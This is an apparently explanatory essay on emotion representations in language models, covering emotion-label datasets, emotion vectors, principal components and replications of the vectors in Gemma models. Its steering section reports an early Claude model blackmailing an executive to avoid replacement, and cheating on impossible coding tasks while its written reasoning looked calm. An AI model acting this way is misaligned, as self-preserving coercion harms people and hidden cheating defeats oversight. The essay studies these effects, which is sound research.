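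Demszky and colleagues also regrouped their 27 emotion labels into Ekman's six. All 12 positive emotions became joy, and remorse became sadness. In their dataset, the word most strongly associated with gratitude is "thanks", and for remorse it is "sorry". If a chatbot replies, "Thanks for catching that! Sorry about the confusion," the reply would probably be labelled as gratitude and remorse under the original scheme, but as joy and sadness after regrouping. An evaluator who counted the regrouped labels over thousands of such apologies could report that the chatbot is often sad.

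A language model trained on the labels scored 0.46 with the full list and 0.64 with Ekman's six, on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect. Merging labels removes many of the opportunities to confuse them, so the higher score doesn't show that the six categories are more accurate as psychology. In the full list, agreement between raters ranged from a kappa of 0.749 for gratitude to 0.095 for grief. In a statistical analysis, all 27 labels carried information that different raters shared. However, the team acknowledges choosing the labels partly because they were easy to interpret, so the test favoured the list.

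The EmoNet list has 40 categories. To build it, Schuhmann, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2025), in *EMONET-FACE*, used GPT-4 to extract emotion nouns from the *Handbook of Emotions*, reduced the result to 170 terms, and grouped these with the help of psychologists. The categories include concentration, fatigue, sourness and intoxication, which many psychologists would not call emotions. The team used the list to label computer-generated faces, and then computer-generated voices in a companion dataset, *EMONET-VOICE* (Schuhmann, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, 2025).

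Both papers cite Barrett's theory. Schuhmann and colleagues accordingly do not claim that the 40 categories are biologically universal, and they allow one face to have several labels. But they fixed the categories in advance and showed raters a face or a voice without the surrounding situation, which in Barrett's theory does much to determine which emotion a person is having. The psychology graduates who rated the faces agreed only weakly, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.19. Reliability for the voices was 0.14. Schuhmann and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to ambiguous expressions rather than careless raters. That may be right, but agreement would also be this low if the 40 categories divided emotion badly.

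### Recognising an emotion and having one

The GoEmotions raters judged which emotion the writer of a comment had expressed. A model that reproduces their labels can recognise emotion in text, which does not require feeling that emotion. EmoNet-Voice similarly states that its labels approximate perceived emotion and do not measure an internal state.

A pattern inside a model that corresponds to "afraid" might represent somebody else's fear, or it might represent the fear that suits the assistant's next reply and influence that reply. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), which summarises a study by Sofroniew and colleagues, claims that such patterns influence behaviour but says that none of the results show whether models feel anything.

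The same post shows why it can be hard to tell whose emotion a pattern represents. In one test, Claude played an assistant reading a company's emails. The pattern for "desperate" became active while Claude read a frightened executive's messages, and again while Claude wrote its own response. Anthropic concludes that these patterns follow whichever emotion is relevant to the text, rather than continuously tracking Claude's own state. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever "desperate" was active would therefore also react to desperation in other people's emails.

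### From 171 words to a map

Sofroniew and colleagues studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. They did not release their code or stories, but Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, reconstructed the procedure:

1. Choose 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "afraid" and "brooding".
2. Have Claude write short stories in which a character experiences each emotion, with 12 stories for each word on each of 100 topics. That makes 205,200 stories.
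3. Feed the stories back into the model and average its activations over each one. The average starts at the 50th token (a token is a word or part of a word), by which point the emotion should be clear.
4. Average the results for each emotion, then subtract the average over all 171 emotions.
5. Remove the patterns that account for half the variation in emotionally neutral dialogues.
6. Look for the main dimensions along which the 171 resulting vectors differ.

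If m_e is the average activation for emotion *e*, the fourth step gives the *emotion vector*

v_e = m_e − (m_1 + m_2 + … + m_171)/171

The sixth step uses *principal component analysis*, which finds the direction in which the vectors differ most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for the most remaining difference, and so on.

In Claude, the first component of the emotion vectors accounted for about 27% of the variation and the second for about 14%. Sofroniew and colleagues compared these components with human ratings from 1977, which cover 45 of the 171 words. The first component correlated with valence at 0.81 and the second with arousal at 0.66, so Russell's circle apparently also appears in a language model. However, these two dimensions leave out about 59% of the variation among the vectors.

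### How the list changes the average

Because of the subtraction in step four, an emotion vector describes how one emotion differs from the rest of the list. Adding or removing other words can therefore change the vector.

In an invented example with only one dimension, pleasantness, suppose a list has four words at +2, +1, −2 and −2. Their mean is −0.25. A further word at −0.5 is then below average. Now add two more unpleasant words at −2:

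| | Mean of the list | The word at −0.5, after subtracting the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Four words | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Six words | −0.83 | +0.33 |

The model's response to the word hasn't changed, but the word's vector now points the other way. Steering with it would push the model towards unpleasantness if the vector was computed from the shorter list, and towards pleasantness if it was computed from the longer one. The distance between any two words' vectors stays the same, because the subtraction shifts both by the same amount.

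Principal components depend on which words are in the list, although the subtraction itself does not affect them. Suppose four words have valence and arousal scores of (+2, +1), (+2, −1), (−2, +1) and (−2, −1). Valence is the leading component, accounting for 80% of the variation. If two words are added at (0, +2), perhaps "astonished" and "alert", and two at (0, −2), perhaps "sleepy" and "sluggish", arousal becomes the leading component, accounting for 56% of the variation, even though the original four words have the same scores as before.

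The list of 171 emotion words repeats some emotions many times. In the Gemma model that Hollowell studied, the vector for "afraid" has a cosine similarity of 0.987 with "scared", 0.983 with "frightened" and 0.933 with "terrified". Hollowell sorted the 171 vectors into ten families, the number used in the original study. The family for fear and feeling overwhelmed has 29 words and the one for low mood has 32, while the one for weariness has four. About a third of the assignments changed when Hollowell repeated the sorting from different random starting points, so the boundaries between families are not firmly fixed.

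As with the jangle fallacy, near-synonyms may be different names for the same pattern. Hollowell collected the 20 passages that most strongly activated each of 16 fear-related vectors. The resulting 320 entries contained only 72 distinct activation peaks, and "frightened" and "scared" shared 19 of their 20 passages. Hollowell compares the group to "a single racing-heart detector". Counting the 16 vectors as 16 separate findings about fear would be a mistake.

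Hollowell also checked whether the model caused the map's apparent tilt towards unpleasant emotions. Of the 171 emotions, 93 fell on the unpleasant side of the leading component. Of the 161 words covered by a larger set of human ratings, 88 fell on that side, fewer than the 101 Hollowell would have expected from the ratings alone. The tilt therefore comes from the choice of words and is not evidence that Gemma has a gloomy view of emotion.

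### What recurs in another model

For the replication, published in September 2026, Hollowell had Claude write 205,200 new stories and passed them through Gemma 2 27B, a base model from Google. Hollowell followed the original procedure wherever Sofroniew and colleagues had described it.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in the leading component | about 27% | 26.7% |
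| Variation in the next component | about 14% | 13.4% |
| Correlation with human valence ratings | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Correlation with human arousal ratings | 0.66 | 0.67 |

With only 45 rated words, the 95% interval for Gemma's valence correlation runs from 0.54 to 0.85, so the two models may not differ on it. A base model has had no training as an assistant, so the result also suggests that this structure comes from learning to predict text.

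Hollowell does not count arousal as replicated, although the arousal correlations look almost identical. Arousal was the second component only when the analysis used all 171 words, and only in the later layers. With random sets of 27 emotions, arousal was no longer the second component about two-thirds of the time, and the typical correlation fell to 0.43. Another team had used 27 emotions and reported that no single component captured arousal. Hollowell attributes the disagreement to the size of the list.

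Hollowell's *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) extended the test to six Gemma 2 models, where the size of the list did not fully explain the results. With only the 45 rated words, arousal dropped to the third component in all six models, although its correlation with human ratings was still between 0.67 and 0.77. Arousal was the second component in five of the six models with a set of 161 words, but in only two with another set of 126. The models evidently distinguish activated emotions from quiet ones, but how important that distinction looks depends on which words the researcher includes.

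### What the word table already contains

Before a language model processes a sentence, it looks up each token's *static embedding*, a fixed list of numbers, in a table. The entry for "bank" is the same whether the sentence is about money or a river. Hollowell used this table to find out how much of the emotional map exists before the model uses any context.

Hollowell averaged the table entries for the words in each story, then followed the usual steps. In Gemma 2 27B, the leading component correlated with human valence ratings at 0.48, and the vectors for "afraid" and "scared" already had a cosine of 0.96. Arousal was mostly missing, with a correlation of 0.18, compared with 0.67 at the layer Hollowell analysed. The other five models gave similar results, though in the smaller ones the valence correlation was close to zero until Hollowell removed the patterns common to neutral text.

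In a simpler test that used no language model, Hollowell split the stories into two halves with different topics and compared the words in each half. Word use alone matched an emotion in one half to the same emotion in the other about 88% of the time, even with single-word emotion names removed. Stories about fear presumably share words such as "trembling" and "breath", whatever the topic. Hollowell concludes that the geometry in these models is "substantially inherited from lexicon and corpus".

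### Who wrote the stories

All of Hollowell's results concern emotion as Claude portrays it in fiction. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, June 2026) varied which model wrote the stories. Two smaller models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, each wrote nine stories for each of the 171 emotions. Each model then read both sets of stories. The table gives the highest correlation with human ratings at any layer.

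| Model reading | Author of the stories | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | Apertus-8B | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Apertus-8B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Apertus-8B | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.83 | 0.41 |

The valence correlation is high in every row, while the arousal correlation depends far more on which model wrote the stories than on which model read them. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity and contain more physical signs of arousal, but they haven't analysed the text to check. Each model wrote only one set, so the difference might also be specific to these two sets.

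The valence figures are somewhat inflated, because each comes from the best of more than 30 layers. When Gemma-4-E4B read Apertus's stories, the correlation had fallen almost to zero by layer 18. A researcher who had chosen that layer in advance would have reported no valence dimension in the model's leading component.

### Emotion or vocabulary?

The map could reflect a real affective structure, in which the model represents situations as pleasant or threatening and uses this to predict what happens next. It could also reflect how emotion words are used in English, where "joyful" and "delighted" occur in similar sentences and "miserable" occurs in different ones.

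Several results favour the vocabulary reading. The static embeddings contain a good part of the valence dimension, and word use alone identifies most of the emotions. The human ratings used as the standard are also ratings of words. In 1977, 300 people rated 151 emotion terms, so a correlation of 0.81 shows that Claude and those people arrange the terms alike. Hollowell also mentions work from the 1950s by Charles Osgood and colleagues, who found that evaluation (good or bad) and activity were leading dimensions of meaning in people's judgements of words generally. If so, running the same procedure on a list of 171 foods or occupations would be a useful control, because it might also produce a leading component that runs from good to bad.

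Other results are hard to explain by vocabulary alone. Anthropic describes prompts in which a user reports taking Tylenol and asks for advice, with only the dose changing between prompts. As the dose rose to a dangerous level, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less so. The doses contain no emotion words, so the model must have connected the larger dose with danger. The arousal correlation also grows from the word table to the later layers, which suggests that the model works out some of this structure from context.

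Hollowell also offers evidence from text that people wrote. Pairs of emotion vectors that point in similar directions tend to become active on the same words, and the two patterns of similarity correlate at 0.907. Much of this agreement follows from arithmetic, because vectors that point almost the same way will give similar readings on nearly any text, so the correlation is weaker evidence than it looks.

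Theories of emotion disagree about what either reading would mean. For Barrett, learned concepts are part of how people have emotions, so finding English emotion concepts in a model would reveal one of the two components, but bodily feeling would still be missing. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) explains that Edmund Rolls rejects this emphasis on the body and defines emotions as states that rewards and punishments produce and that set goals for action. On this view, the map would matter less than how it relates to reward. Hollowell cites a 2026 study by Han, Chalmers and Izmailov in which a direction derived from rewards in reinforcement learning aligned closely with the valence dimension of emotion vectors (R² = 0.948).

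### What steering adds

Sofroniew and colleagues added emotion vectors to Claude's activations to see whether its behaviour changed. According to Anthropic, vectors for pleasant emotions made the model prefer whichever activity it was reading about. In a test where the assistant can avoid replacement by blackmailing an executive, the "desperate" vector increased blackmail and the "calm" vector reduced it. The two vectors had the same effects on cheating in programming tasks with impossible requirements. The blackmail test used an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that blackmailed in 22% of cases without an added vector, whereas the released version rarely does.

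These experiments show that the patterns influence the behaviour rather than merely accompany it. Steering towards "desperate" sometimes increased cheating while the model's written reasoning remained composed, so an observer would have missed the pattern's influence. Neither Hollowell nor van der Ben and colleagues steered their models, so their replications support the map but not the effects on behaviour.

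Steering also provides some evidence for categories finer than Russell's two scales, valence and arousal. Desperation and nervousness are both unpleasant and high in arousal, yet increasing "desperate" and *reducing* "nervous" both led to more blackmail. Anthropic suggests that less nervousness removed the model's hesitation. Moderate steering toward anger also increased blackmail, but under strong steering the model told the whole company about the executive's affair and lost its leverage. A researcher would not have predicted these differences from valence and arousal alone.

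The experiments cannot show that "desperate" is the right name for what the vector contains, because adding the vector could change the model's behaviour even if the name were wrong. The vector came from stories about desperate people, who may often break rules in fiction. Adding it could make the model continue the kind of plot in which someone with no other options does something wrong. Researchers could test this by deriving one vector from stories in which desperate characters behave honourably and another from stories in which they don't. If only the second vector increased blackmail, the effect would come from the plot more than the emotion.

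The effects of "calm" and "desperate" may not be two separate findings. Each vector is a difference from the average across a list of emotion words, dozens of which describe fear or low mood. Adding the "calm" vector may therefore partly subtract distress. If so, the two experiments push the model in opposite directions along much the same line.

A shorter list of emotion words could have hidden the result. The six-way grouping of GoEmotions puts nervousness under fear, and desperation would probably go there too. If Sofroniew and colleagues had combined stories about both into a single "fear" vector, the two effects might have partly cancelled, and the team could have concluded that fear has little to do with blackmail. If they had used the 27 GoEmotions labels, they would have had no "calm" vector to test. Renaming the vectors would not change the effects they did find, because adding the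 same vectors to this model's activations would still make it blackmail more or less often.
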